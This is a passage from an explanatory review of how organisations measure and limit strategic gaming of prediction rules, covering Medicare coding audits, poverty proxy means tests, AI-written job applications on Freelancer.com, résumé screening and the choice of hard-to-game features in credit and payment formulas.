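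The researchers simulated audits guided by a ranking that puts two contracts in the right order only 65% to 70% of the time. In the favourable case, auditing a tenth of the contracts found 83.6% of the misreporting, compared with 10% for random audits. That case assumes misreporting rates with a mean of 10% and a variance of 6%, which is very large for that mean. If contracts are of equal size, the average misreported diagnosis then comes from a contract with a 70% misreporting rate. When misreporting was more common and more even (a mean of 30% and a variance of 2%), the same audits found less than 20% of it. The second case seems closer to MedPAC's findings, since eight of the ten largest organisations coded at least 5 percentage points above the legal cut. Auditors using a ranking would therefore find more misreporting than they would with random audits, but probably not eight times as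 much.

### Household assets as a test of poverty

Welfare agencies in poorer countries face a similar problem. Many poor households have no payslip or tax return, so agencies use proxy means tests, which estimate poverty from things that are easier to observe than income, such as a household's roof, water supply and appliances. A household can look poorer than it is by hiding its television. An insurer can profit from a diagnosis at any risk score, but hiding an asset helps a household only if it makes the household eligible.

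*Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, a 2009 paper by César Martinelli and Susan Parker, studies applicants to Oportunidades, a Mexican programme that made cash payments to poor families. It compares what households said they owned with what officials found when they visited. Many applicants concealed possessions, especially cars and trucks. Some also claimed things they lacked, such as a toilet, tap water or a concrete floor. Martinelli and Parker attribute these false claims to embarrassment, and found that lacking a good was more embarrassing the more households owned it. Larger benefits led applicants to conceal possessions more often and falsely claim them less often.

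They used these responses to estimate a separate cost of lying for each good, which an agency needs in order to decide which questions to keep. The results also show that a feature's natural behaviour can differ from the truth, since some households would claim to have a toilet when they did not, even with no money at stake. An agency that assumed people answer honestly without incentives would underestimate how much its payments changed what they said.

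Households can also change what they own, which would be a more serious harm. A family may go without a television if it would lose its benefits by owning one. *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes a nationwide experiment in Indonesia that tested this. While updating its register of about 25 million poorer households, the government added questions in randomly chosen provinces about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards.

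In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere, but the difference later faded. Television sales and actual SIM card ownership did not change. People apparently underreported their televisions but kept buying them, as one would expect if giving a false answer is much easier than going without a television.

The experiment is good evidence that adding a question does little to distort what people buy. It is weaker evidence about the cost of changing a feature, because the households saw the questions but not the formula. A family that did not know whether, or how much, a television counted had little reason to give one up. If the government published the weights, people might respond more.

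*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines Colombia's poverty score. Households that scored below 47 qualified for several programmes. At first, the main sign of manipulation was that some local politicians timed household interviews around elections. Later, the number of households dropped sharply at the threshold, with too many just below it and too few just above. This drop appeared at about the time the government gave local officials the formula for the score, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

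### From a cluster at the threshold to a cost

Economists call such a cluster bunching, and its size can be converted into a manipulation cost. Suppose qualifying is worth B to every household, and lowering the score by d points costs ½cd². A household just above the threshold can qualify for almost nothing. One further away has to pay more, and at some distance Δ the cost equals the benefit. The last household to manipulate is therefore indifferent:

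½ · c · Δ² = B, so c = 2B/Δ²

If qualifying is worth $100 and the last household moves 5 points, c is 200/25 = $8 per point squared. Moving one point then costs $4, and moving five costs $100.

Researchers can't observe Δ because the data contain only the scores after manipulation. They estimate how many households would have had each score without manipulation, using a smooth curve through the scores far from the threshold or data from before the rule existed. Suppose they estimate 1,000 households at each point above the threshold, and the data contain 5,000 more households just below it than estimated. If every household close enough to get below the threshold manipulated its score, the extra households came from the first 5 points above it, so Δ is 5.

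The estimate of c depends more on Δ than on B. If B is really $200, c doubles from $8 to $16. If Δ is 4 points instead of 5, c rises to $12.50, and if Δ is 6, c falls to about $5.60. B is uncertain too, since a household may qualify for several years of benefits or may not know what they are worth.

Differences in ability cause a larger error. Suppose only half of the households know how to change their score, or are willing to. The 5,000 extra households must then have come from up to 10 points above the threshold, and c for those who manipulate is 200/100 = $2. The first estimate is four times too high for them and far too low for everyone else. The cluster is the same size in both cases, but the scores above the threshold can help distinguish them. If everyone manipulates, the first 5 points should be empty, while if half do, the first 10 points should be half full.

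When officials collude, the cost of gaming no longer depends on how far the score moves. An official who fills in the form can lower a score by 15 points as easily as by 2. If he charges every household $60, gaming costs $60 whatever the change in score, and the formula's c doesn't describe any household. If he does it in return for votes, the household may pay nothing, and the relevant benefit is what the votes are worth to a politician. The link with competitive elections suggests that something like this happened in Colombia, so it would be a mistake to read the cluster there as a measure of what it costs a poor family to deceive an interviewer. Detailed rules don't necessarily prevent such collusion. *Targeting with Agents*, a 2013 paper by Paul Niehaus and others that Kaur and colleagues cite, shows that adding criteria can improve a rule statistically while making it harder to enforce.

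A cluster can also have innocent causes. A common type of house might happen to give a score of 46, and an analyst who expected a smooth curve would count its residents as cheats. The Colombian evidence is persuasive because the scores can be compared with those from before officials knew the formula, which largely prevents this mistake. The comparison doesn't separate out households that really become poorer, for example by selling an asset or working less to stay eligible. Their scores fall because their circumstances have changed, and what they lose is not a cost of gaming.

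Even a correct c applies only to the score as a whole. It is the cost of lowering the score through the least costly combination of answers under the current weights, so it changes when the agency changes the weights. An agency therefore can't use bunching to decide whether to stop asking about televisions or about floors. That decision requires a cost for each item, which Martinelli and Parker could estimate only because someone had visited the homes and checked the answers.

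## What happened when AI made application letters cheap to write

All these methods measure the cost of gaming at a particular time, and a new tool can quickly make the measurement outdated. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, writing fluent text tailored to a particular reader became much easier. The economist Judd Kessler told Fortune (2026) that a good application letter used to take a few hours and now takes seconds or minutes.

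A letter tailored to a job was informative because it took more effort from some applicants than from others. Suppose a tailored letter improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth $3. Someone who knows the work can write one in a few minutes, using $1 worth of time, while someone who doesn't would need $4 worth. Only the first applicant writes one, so the employer can tell them apart, as in Spence's signalling model. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents for both, both send tailored letters and the employer can no longer tell them apart. Employers should then stop rewarding tailored letters and rely on other features.

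Application letters were informative because some applicants found them harder to write than others, and they became less useful when AI made writing them equally easy for everyone. In the earlier worked example, differences in gaming ability did not make the feature informative.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. AI may reduce mistakes, for example, by helping a skilled programmer hide poor English that is irrelevant to the job.

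Stronger applicants may also be able to stand out by putting more into their letters. In Vaccari's model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), AI saves weaker applicants the most effort, so a slightly better letter no longer sets anyone apart. A much better one might, but it can take more resources in total than the old letter did. Those resources include the AI tool's fees, so an AI company that changes its fees can also change how much employers learn from letters.

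### Before and after on a freelance platform

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score all the proposals written before ChatGPT's release and about 39% of the later ones on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job post. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal lost all its tailoring points if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. Scores ranged from 0 to 18.

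Before ChatGPT, workers applied an average of only a minute and a half after opening a job post, according to click records. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when they took longer. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer on the application were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent, but they could partly infer it from how tailored the proposal was.

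In April 2023 the platform added a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT's release. Before the release, a worker who doubled their time on a proposal typically gained only about 0.4 points.

The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the months after late March 2024. The middle rows show how much less a worker would have to charge to get the same advantage in hiring.

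| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star finish for 3 more points | 5.2 percentage points | None |

Time spent on the application predicted five-star work almost as well as before. Careful applicants were still better workers, but they could no longer be identified from their proposals. Reputation, a score based mainly on past work and reviews, also still predicted good work.

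Galdin and Silbert could observe performance only for workers who were hired. Someone hired despite a poor proposal probably had other strengths, which would make proposals look less informative than they were. This bias should have weakened once employers gave proposals less weight, so it is unlikely to explain why the link between proposals and performance disappeared.

The standard deviation of proposal scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, probably because some workers used AI and others did not, so a high score became partly a sign of AI use.

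#### What the launch of the writing tool changed

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by comparing the words in a letter with those in the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. The tool was available to members who paid at least $8.95 a month for up to 100 applications, or about 9 cents each if they used them all.

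Cui and colleagues compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The increase was largest for people who had previously written the least tailored letters, so the tool narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with an average callback rate of about 7%. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks began to weaken in the first month. It weakened by about 51% among employers who had recently hired on the platform and 29% among the others, perhaps because experienced employers noticed sooner that letters had changed.

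Employers also gave less credit for tailoring in letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for these letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Employers could not see who had used it, so people who wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. But some of these people may have used ChatGPT, which the data don't record, so the 36% probably overstates the loss to those who used no AI.

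Users of the tool did not clearly benefit. Cui and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that access raised callback rates. Their November 2026 revision still estimates a gain of 5.2%, but this does not hold up in their checks for other differences between the two groups. One would expect this if a better letter helped its writer but each became less valuable as better letters spread.

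*Labor market signals*, a paper accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026, reports two field experiments from outside this platform. AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. Disclosure of AI use might therefore protect people who write their own letters, if employers can check whether it is accurate.

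### Who gained and who lost

Employers on Freelancer.com began relying more on workers' records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger after the tool launched, although the link between reputation and final offers barely changed. A good record is harder to produce than a letter because it takes completed jobs and satisfied customers. The change favours established workers over newcomers, who may be just as able but have no reviews.

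In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the platform also rose, from 13% to 21%. Applications per job increased from 29 to 63, and the average application's chance of success fell by more than half. AI may have contributed by making it easier to apply, but the before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes in the market.

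Neither study directly observed whether employers began hiring less able people, but Galdin and Silbert estimated this by modeling the market before ChatGPT, then removing written signals while keeping everything else the same. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5% and workers' total gains from the market by 4%. Employers' gains rise by less than 1%, because the less able workers they hire also charge less.

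These losses depend on two features of the estimated market. First, more able workers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle when applicants compete mainly on price. Second, reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert infer from the proposals. A good record may therefore predict good work but not replace what employers used to learn from letters.

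The observed changes give the simulation only limited support. Average winning bids in Galdin and Silbert's data fell by 4.6%, close to the model's prediction. But average bids overall fell by 4.4%, so the drop in winning bids isn't clear evidence that employers had turned to cheaper applicants. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, job completion, bids or wages in the five months after the tool's launch. This makes a large immediate loss less likely, but a less able worker can still fill and finish a job, and five months may be too short for the market to adjust.

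### Rewriting every résumé before scoring it

Many large employers use software to screen résumés before anyone reads them. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) studies applicants who can have AI rewrite their résumés for free, but whose tools differ in quality. When rewriting is free, the quality of the tool determines how far someone can raise their score. If one group has a better tool, its qualified members are usually more likely to pass the screen than equally qualified members of the other group, and never less likely.

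One proposed remedy is for the employer to rewrite every résumé with its own AI, score both the submitted and the rewritten version, and use the higher score. The employer can do this without knowing who used AI. It helps applicants who submitted a plain résumé a lot but those who already used a good tool only a little, because a second rewrite changes much less than the first.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this never widens the gap between the groups or lowers the share of qualified applicants who pass, as long as the employer's best cut-off stays the same. In their model, the employer wants to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. The cut-off stays the same if the employer's tool is no better than the best one applicants have. If the employer's tool is at least as good as the applicants' tools, repeating the rewrite many times shrinks the gap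 towards zero.

The method was tested on 520 résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. A random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, and so could the employer. The other applicants had a weaker tool or none. The table shows the results when they had none.

| | One version scored | Both versions scored |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified designers accepted | 22% | 38% |
| Gap between groups, designer job | 27 points | 1 point |
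| Qualified project managers accepted | 11% | 14% |
| Gap between groups, manager job | 10 points | 5 points |

When the second group had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gaps were at most 4 points before the remedy, which hardly changed them. The test is also easier than real hiring in one respect. A résumé counted as "qualified" if it came from the right occupation, so the software only had to distinguish designers from project managers, rather than good designers from bad ones.

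The remedy removes differences in gaming ability, but it can't recover anything that the original writing revealed about the applicant. It also assumes that AI changes only the style of a résumé. If applicants let a tool invent experience, a second rewrite would only improve the wording of the false claims. The choice of tool may also matter when the screening software is itself a language model. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that does not depend on the candidate's quality.

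An employer could instead ignore the written material. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, prove that as gaming ability becomes more unequal, the best rule comes close to selecting on credentials and work history alone. They consider every possible rule, not just linear ones, and count the effort applicants waste on gaming as a loss. They also assume that gaming ability is unrelated to hidden quality among applicants with the same credentials. That assumption may be wrong if AI helps weaker applicants most, as the cover-letter studies suggest.

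When written material still has some value, Qian and Yu propose two routes. Applicants with strong credentials are accepted without submitting anything further, and some of the others can qualify by meeting a demanding written standard. Gaming ability has an upper limit in their model, so the employer can set a standard that even the unsuitable applicants who are best at gaming won't find worth meeting. But the employer has to know that limit, and a better AI tool could suddenly raise it.

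### How long a cost estimate lasts

A measurement of how hard a feature is to game applies only to the tools people had at the time. In 2022 a tailored proposal looked fairly hard to game, because it took fresh effort for every job. A year later it took one click, while a good work record still took months to build. The ranking of the two features by difficulty had changed, so an employer using the old ranking would have put too much weight on proposals.

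The change was also too large to treat as ordinary error. An estimate of the effort a letter takes can be off by a factor of two and still be useful, but if the writing time falls from two hours to two minutes, the old estimate is 60 times too high.

Employers can watch for such changes before seeing how new hires perform. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average worker's proposal score was steady before ChatGPT and jumped when the platform launched its tool. The jump was visible in the applications, but checking whether proposals still predicted good work required hundreds of finished jobs. A sudden rise in a feature doesn't prove gaming, since people may have improved, but it is a good reason to measure the cost of gaming again.

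Employers can ask a random sample of applicants to write a second letter under supervision, without AI, and compare it with the one they submitted. They can also switch to features that new tools have affected less. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. These cost the employer more than reading a letter, so they make the most sense for valuable jobs.

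The Nairobi estimates need the same caution because they describe how hard it was for people to change their phone use before 2020. Software that sends messages for its owner could make it even easier to send more texts, while receiving more calls would still depend on other people phoning. A lender using the estimates today would need to check whether they still hold, including their ranking of which behaviors are harder to change.

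## Choosing features that predict alike but are harder to game

Many features carry overlapping information, so a lender that knows roughly how hard each one is to game can choose between them. Calls made, calls received and the number of people called all reflect how sociable a borrower is. If they predict repayment about equally well, the lender loses little accuracy by relying on whichever is hardest to game.

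### Finding the alternatives

Björkegren and colleagues had to look for such alternatives while planning their Nairobi experiment, because they could measure gaming costs for only a few dozen of the app's 1,000 features. They first discarded features that had the same value in at least 95% of observations. Then they used LASSO to predict dozens of traits, such as income, marital status and number of close friends, from phone use in weeks without incentives. They listed every feature that LASSO kept for at least one trait.

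For each listed feature, the researchers looked for others that might predict similarly. Some came from the same area of behaviour. For example, if LASSO had picked the number of texts sent at night, they considered the number of people texted at night. They also considered activity in the opposite direction, such as texts received, which might be harder to game because someone else has to send them. Other candidates were substitutes, such as WhatsApp for texting. They added any feature whose correlation with a listed one was at least 0.75, although they had originally planned a threshold of 0.9. Finally, they ran LASSO again without features that would be hard to explain to participants, such as standard deviations, and without yes-or-no features that had a numerical counterpart.

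An alternative was useful only if it still predicted the trait. The researchers compared the R² of three-feature models built from the alternatives with that of three-feature models built from the original features. They also checked how well each alternative predicted on its own, since a model with two strong features can predict well even if the third is weak. They kept several alternatives that predicted reasonably well and that they expected to differ from the originals in the cost of gaming them.

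The experiment then tested these guesses. As expected, incoming calls were harder to game than outgoing calls, but the same was not true of texts. A lender that had relied on intuition and switched from texts sent to texts received would have gained almost no protection.

In their main paper, Björkegren and colleagues plot each feature's estimated cost against how well it predicts income or intelligence by itself. Features that predict about equally well have very different costs, and one of the best predictors, the phone's average battery level, is easy to game. The very high estimates are unreliable, but a lender can use the large differences among the low ones, such as the 14-fold gap between texts sent and calls made.

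### How the income rule changed

The income rules that participants faced show what the cost estimates changed. Weights are in cents per action.

| Feature | Cost parameter | Naive rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule puts 73% less weight on texts sent than the naive rule does, drops texts received and adds evening texts. It puts only 13% less weight on calls made, which are much harder to game. When nobody was gaming, the two rules predicted almost equally well, with errors of $3.57 for the naive rule and $3.58 for the robust one.

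According to the response formula, someone with typical gaming ability could raise their payment by 5.4 cents under the naive rule, mostly by sending fewer texts, and by 1.2 cents under the robust rule. The model predicts that gaming will raise the naive rule's error by 13 cents, from $3.57 to $3.70. Shifts of 5 cents are too small to cause that increase, so most of it must come from a few simulated people with very high gaming ability. This part of the prediction is especially uncertain because the experiment revealed little about how good any one person was at gaming.

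Björkegren and colleagues describe the change as replacing texts received with evening texts, which are harder to game. This is true of a single text, but people send and receive fewer texts in four evening hours than in a whole week. Changing evening texts by one standard deviation costs more than changing texts sent by one standard deviation only if the standard deviation of evening texts is at least 78% as large as that of texts sent. The two features also overlap, since a text sent at 8 pm counts toward both. A person who doesn't send that text earns 0.228 cents, but the cost model assumes that people have to change each feature separately. The case for giving texts less weight is therefore stronger than the case for using evening texts in particular.

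### When a substitute is good enough

We can use the earlier worked example, in which half the people can game the feature, to see how closely a substitute must track the trait. The squared error in that example was 0.25 at full weight and 0.14 at the best weight of 0.77.

Suppose there is a feature that nobody can game and whose correlation with the trait is r. Used alone, it has an error of 1 − r². This is below the naive rule's error of 0.25 if r is more than 0.87, but below the 0.14 achieved by lowering the weight on the gameable feature only if r is more than 0.93. A lender who compares the substitute only with the naive rule may therefore switch features when lowering the weight would have been enough.

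The lender can also use both features. If the gameable one has weight β, it leaves a share 1 − β of the trait unexplained, and the substitute predicts that remainder as well as it predicts the whole. The error is then

error = (1 − β)² · (1 − r²) + β⁴/4

The table shows the lowest error for two substitutes, one of which has a correlation equal to the Nairobi threshold.

| Correlation of substitute with trait | Substitute alone | Gameable feature alone | Both |
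|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

A substitute with a correlation of 0.75 would be a bad replacement for the gameable feature, but adding it lets the lender lower that feature's weight from 0.77 to 0.66 and still predict better than before. At a correlation of 0.93, using both features cuts the error to about a third of the error with either one alone.

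If the lender in this example cares only about prediction, it should keep some weight on the gameable feature unless the substitute is perfect. With a substitute at 0.93, giving the gameable feature a weight of 0.1 reduces the error by about 0.026, while gaming adds back only 0.000025. Gaming adds so little at small weights because the error it causes grows with the fourth power of the weight. Dropping the feature would spare people the effort of gaming it, but it would make the predictions worse.

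This argument assumes that the lender can lower one weight without lowering the others. Many organisations cannot, and dropping a feature may then be their best option.

### When one penalty has to fit every feature

Kaur and colleagues study an organisation that must keep its existing method of building rules. A public agency, for instance, may have to defend every departure from standard practice when it changes its regulations. In their model, it can drop features and it can apply ridge regression to the rest. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

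error on old data + λ · (sum of squared weights)

A larger λ shrinks the weights more. Unlike LASSO, ridge regression rarely makes a weight exactly zero. Its penalty also doesn't include the cost of gaming, so the agency can't use it to shrink a feature's weight more just because the feature is easy to game.

Costs are quadratic, gaming leaves the trait unchanged, and every organisation that games the rule has the same costs. Gaming therefore raises every score by the same amount, which Kaur and colleagues write as θ′H⁻¹θ, where θ is the list of weights and H the cost matrix. If b is the intercept, measured from its value in the old data, the error after gaming is

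error = loss from using the wrong weights + (b + θ′H⁻¹θ)² + noise

An agency that fits its rule to ungamed data sets b to zero, so the whole squared shift counts as error. Kaur and colleagues compare such a rule with an ideal one that also has b = 0 but can give each feature any weight. They prove that, for any set of features and the best λ for that set, the extra error is at most

predictive loss − manipulability gain + heterogeneity gap

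Predictive loss is the information in the dropped features that can't be recovered from the remaining ones. It is small when a dropped feature has a close substitute. Manipulability gain is the reduction in harm from gaming, where that harm includes the accuracy lost by making a rule resistant to gaming. The heterogeneity gap is the loss from using a single λ for features that differ in how easy they are to game, and it is zero if they are all equally easy to game.

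The predictive loss from dropping a feature is always at least as large as the manipulability gain, because the ideal rule could already give that feature a weight of zero if doing so helped. In this model, reducing gaming is therefore never enough to justify dropping a feature. A feature is worth dropping only if keeping it forces the agency to use a λ that is wrong for the other features.

#### An example with four features

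Kaur and colleagues illustrate this with four features. The first predicts well but is very easy to game, the second is a proxy that has a 0.9 correlation with the first, and the last two are less predictive but harder to game. Their inverse costs are 8, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so the first feature moves 16 times as far as the last for the same reward. The best weights without gaming are 1.6, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7. These numbers imply the following errors after gaming, excluding noise.

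| Rule | λ | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0 | 1.60, 1.20, 1.00, 0.70 | 561 |
| Same prediction for everyone | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 11.16 |
| Ridge, all four features | 7.4 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.20, 0.16 | 7.75 |
| Ridge, without the first feature | 2.7 | 0, 0.76, 0.43, 0.32 | 6.45 |
| Ideal rule | – | 0.12, 0.62, 0.55, 0.54 | 5.97 |

If the agency keeps the first feature, it needs such a high λ to control gaming that the other three lose most of their weight. Without that feature, it can use a much lower λ. Dropping the feature gives a predictive loss of 0.49 and a manipulability gain of 0.22, and using a single λ adds a gap of 0.21, so the error is 0.48 above the ideal (0.49 − 0.22 + 0.21). With all four features, the gap due to the single λ is 1.78. The ideal rule keeps the easily gamed feature at a low weight, as in the worked example with two features.

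The theorem helps explain these patterns but is less useful for predicting their size. In this example, its upper limit on the heterogeneity gap for the best set is more than 100,000, while the actual gap is 0.21. So an agency would need to calculate the error of each candidate set directly.

Two variations show how the decision to keep a feature depends on the others available. In the first, two features are easy to game. If they are about equally easy, the agency should often keep both and raise λ. Once the difference between them is large enough, it should drop the easier one, and if both become easy enough to game, it should drop both. In the second, the proxy predicts nothing that the gameable feature does not, so an ordinary regression would give it a weight of zero. The proxy can still be worth keeping because it recovers much of the lost information if the agency drops the gameable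 feature. An agency that removes redundant features before considering gaming could therefore discard a proxy it would later need.

#### Searching through the combinations

With 30 features there are more than a billion possible sets, too many to test them all. Kaur and colleagues propose a shortcut for an agency that wants to limit how many features it uses. For each value of λ, their algorithm first lets every feature be partly included, with a share between 0 and 1, and finds the shares that minimise the error after gaming. It keeps the features with the largest shares, then adds, drops or swaps one feature at a time while this lowers the error. Finally, it picks the best λ.

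The algorithm found the best solution in all 30 simulated test problems. Each had 18 features, of which a rule could use at most five, so it was small enough to solve by checking every set. Keeping the features with the largest shares, without the swaps, found the best solution in only 18 problems. A simpler method that added one feature at a time and then made the same swaps found it in 29, so the test doesn't show much advantage from the more elaborate start. Shrinkage mattered more, since the best set without a ridge penalty typically had an error 34% higher than the best set with one.

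### A simulated Medicare formula

Kaur and colleagues applied the algorithm to the payment formula for private Medicare plans. A 2025 policy proposal by Kronick and others would remove the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to the coding gap between private plans and traditional Medicare. Kaur and colleagues asked whether a formula could keep some of these diagnoses and still predict well after upcoding.

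The case study used 5,000 simulated patients whose diagnoses came from a model of self-reported health conditions, which payment incentives should not affect. The simulated data included 30 of the formula's 115 conditions, some of them from six of the ten suspect groups. Kaur and colleagues generated each patient's spending from Medicare's published weights plus random noise, then used the quadratic model to simulate how insurers would respond to each rule.

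A rule with 25 conditions and the best λ had an error about 40% lower than ridge regression on all 30 conditions. It also did better than rules built by removing the suspect groups, by choosing conditions only for how well they predict, or by choosing them only for how hard they are to game. A rule with 20 conditions had the lowest error, but the 25-condition rule did almost as well. The 20-condition rule kept some of the six suspect groups, while the 25-condition rule kept all six and dropped less suspect conditions.

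The result that all six can stay depends heavily on values for ease of gaming that Kaur and colleagues set by hand. They gave every condition a minimum of 0.03 and added up to 1 for suspect groups, in proportion to their contribution to the coding gap. They then cut the added amount to a quarter of its size, explaining that the larger values would "mechanically favor exclusion". The most suspect group went from about 34 times as easy to game as an ordinary condition to about nine times, before further adjustments for related diagnoses. The reduction is reasonable if the purpose is to show that exclusion is not always best, but it cannot show that Medicare should keep these particular diagnoses, because nobody has measured whether nine or 34 is closer to the truth.

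The size of the improvement also depends on the simulation, which was built so that diagnoses explain 80% of the differences in spending. If real spending is much less predictable, random variation will account for more of every rule's error, and the percentage gain from a better rule will be smaller. The same costs determined both the choice of features and the simulated response, so the test doesn't show how the chosen rule would perform if those costs were wrong.

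### What a lower intercept would do

The agency in the main model has to accept an error that it could remove by changing the intercept. In the four-feature example, the naive rule has an error of 561 because gaming makes every score 23.7 points too high. Lowering the intercept by 23.7 brings the error to zero, apart from noise, while the best combination of feature selection and ridge regression leaves an error of 6.45. Kaur and colleagues prove that this correction is always the best policy if the agency knows the costs and can change the intercept.

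In a simulation where everyone had equal gaming ability, Björkegren and colleagues likewise found that making gaming easier did not reduce accuracy, although people wasted more effort on it. When abilities differed but all features were equally hard to game, their robust method shrank the weights much as ridge regression does. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' result that a single λ works well for similar features.

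The main theorem therefore applies to agencies that can't or don't adjust the intercept for gaming. Medicare doesn't fit this description well, since it already makes a similar adjustment by cutting private plans' risk scores by 5.9%. The case study compares its rules with versions that have no such adjustment, so the 40% improvement would probably be smaller if every rule could have one.

The argument for selecting features becomes stronger when gaming ability varies. Suppose each insurer's response is the typical response multiplied by its own gaming ability, γ, which is unrelated to the trait and the features. Once the agency has lowered the intercept by the average shift, the error from gaming is

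variance of γ · (θ′H⁻¹θ)²

This has the same form as the error in the main model, where the agency did not adjust the intercept. If the variance of γ is 1, the two errors are identical, so every ridge and ideal error in the four-feature table still holds even though the agency now adjusts the intercept freely. A smaller variance has the same effect as making all the features harder to game. The trade-offs Kaur and colleagues describe therefore also apply to agencies that correct for average gaming, as long as the insurers differ in ability.

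#### When costs are uncertain or unequal

Kaur and colleagues handle unequal costs by calculating a fixed rule's worst-case error, instead of its average error, when the true costs could be anywhere within a known range. The same calculation gives the error for the worst-served insurer when insurers' costs are spread across that range.

In Kaur and colleagues' simplest example, a single feature has a best weight of 1 and an inverse cost between 0.5 and 2.5. An agency that keeps the full weight and bases its intercept on the midpoint, 1.5, could be wrong by up to 1 in either direction, so its worst squared error is 1. Ridge regression with a weight of 0.5 and no intercept correction has a worst squared error of 0.64. They conclude that shrinking weights can be safer than relying on an intercept that may be wrong.

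But the agency could both shrink the weight and adjust the intercept. By their formula, a weight of 0.5 with the best fixed intercept has a worst error of 0.31, less than half that of shrinkage alone. Lower weights reduce the uncertainty about how much people will game, and the intercept then removes the predictable part of what is left.

In a second example, a proxy has a correlation of 0.98 with the uncertain feature, and the agency knows what the proxy costs to game. Ridge regression has a worst error of about 0.24 with both features and about 0.17 with the proxy alone, which favours dropping the uncertain feature. Here too, the comparison leaves out the intercept. The agency could use the proxy at its ordinary weight, subtract the shift exactly because it knows the proxy's cost, and have an error of 0.04 whatever the other feature costs to game. A feature whose gaming can be predicted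 may therefore be more useful than one that is harder to game but whose cost is unknown.

Kaur and colleagues also consider an agency that chooses its features using the wrong costs. Mistakes about the costs of dropped features do no further harm, since nobody has a reason to game those features. For the features the agency keeps, the limit on the change in error is proportional to the fourth power of the overall size of the weights, so halving every weight reduces that limit to a sixteenth. These results apply to a rule the agency has already chosen and don't guarantee that it chose the right features. Kaur and colleagues leave the design of rules for uncertain costs to later work.

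### The case for leaving features out

In its 2024 changes to the payment formula, Medicare removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina to make payments less sensitive to heavier coding, according to Kaur and colleagues. It also combined related diabetes diagnoses, with and without complications, by giving them the same weight.

Removing a diagnosis from the model ends the reward for recording it, but also ends the extra payment for patients who really have it. Insurers then have a reason to avoid these patients, unless other diagnoses on their records bring in enough payment to replace what was lost. Predictive loss measures how serious this problem is. Removing malnutrition, for example, would cause little loss if most malnourished patients had other recorded illnesses that accounted for their costs.

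Equal weights remove the incentive to exaggerate a disease but can increase the incentive to invent one. Suppose diabetes adds $1,000 to a patient's yearly costs without complications and $3,000 with them, and half of diabetic patients have complications. With separate weights, an insurer gains $2,000 by recording a simple case as a complicated one. With a common weight of $2,000, it gains nothing by doing so, but adding a simple case to a healthy member's record now brings in $2,000 instead of $1,000. The common weight therefore helps if exaggeration is the main problem, but may make things worse if invention is. An agency would need to estimate the cost of each kind of gaming separately to know which is more likely.

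#### Exclusion in the Nairobi data

Björkegren and colleagues used their cost estimates to simulate a lender that bans the features it considers easiest to game. They fitted LASSO rules using only the half of the features that were hardest to game, and then only the hardest quarter. The table compares the predicted errors when people can see the rules. Its naive and robust rules are versions that the researchers refitted after the experiment.

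| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, all features | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Harder half only | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Hardest quarter only | $3.615 | $4.999 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.591 | $4.975 |

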